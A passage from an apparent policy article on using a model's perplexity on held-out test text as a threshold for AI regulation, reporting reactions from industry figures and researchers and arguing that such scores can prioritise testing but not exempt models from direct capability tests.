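Regulators would still have to choose what text to use. A model trained mainly on biology papers may predict OpenAI's code badly and still be dangerous in a laboratory. Pachocki acknowledges a milder version of this problem, since code is a poor guide to the general abilities of OpenAI's early models, GPT-2 and GPT-3. Regulators could test models on several kinds of text, including some from each dangerous field, and set a limit for each kind. They would have to keep those texts out of every developer's training data.

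### How others responded

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, supported the proposal and published a result for the company's MAI-2 base model. According to thezvi, the model's score on OpenAI's test text was 0.819, close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores are directly comparable because Microsoft and OpenAI use the same tokenizer. Suleyman called this a special case and suggested that other comparisons might need bits per byte and different test texts.

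Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits on, and hoped other companies would publish theirs. Another METR employee, who posts as Tenobrus, wasn't sure it was exactly the right measure but thought it was much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient training.

The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve was an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely, but possible because the sample of test text was small. He also raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort comparisons even between one company's models. According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

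Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and Pachocki agrees that this was not clear in advance. This is a serious problem for anyone setting a limit, because a score of 0.70 can't be traced to a particular harm the way a test of working exploits can. Mowshowitz adds that almost everything about AI was improving at the same time, so the link between lower perplexity and better mathematics may be partly coincidence.

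In a statement on 30 November, OpenAI said that the most promising basis for shared thresholds was perplexity used "alongside other evaluations", and that the standards must accommodate different technical approaches. Perplexity is most useful for comparing successive models from one developer, because the tokenizer and the test text can stay the same. A sudden improvement from one model to the next is a good reason to run expensive tests early, before anyone has built a scaffold for the new model or tuned it to follow instructions.

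A regulator can reasonably use compute or perplexity to decide which models get the fullest testing first, but neither is a good basis for exempting a model from testing. A model within both limits could still be dangerous because of its training data, later training or tools. It should therefore have to undergo direct tests of the dangerous capability, with enough elicitation to make a low score believable.
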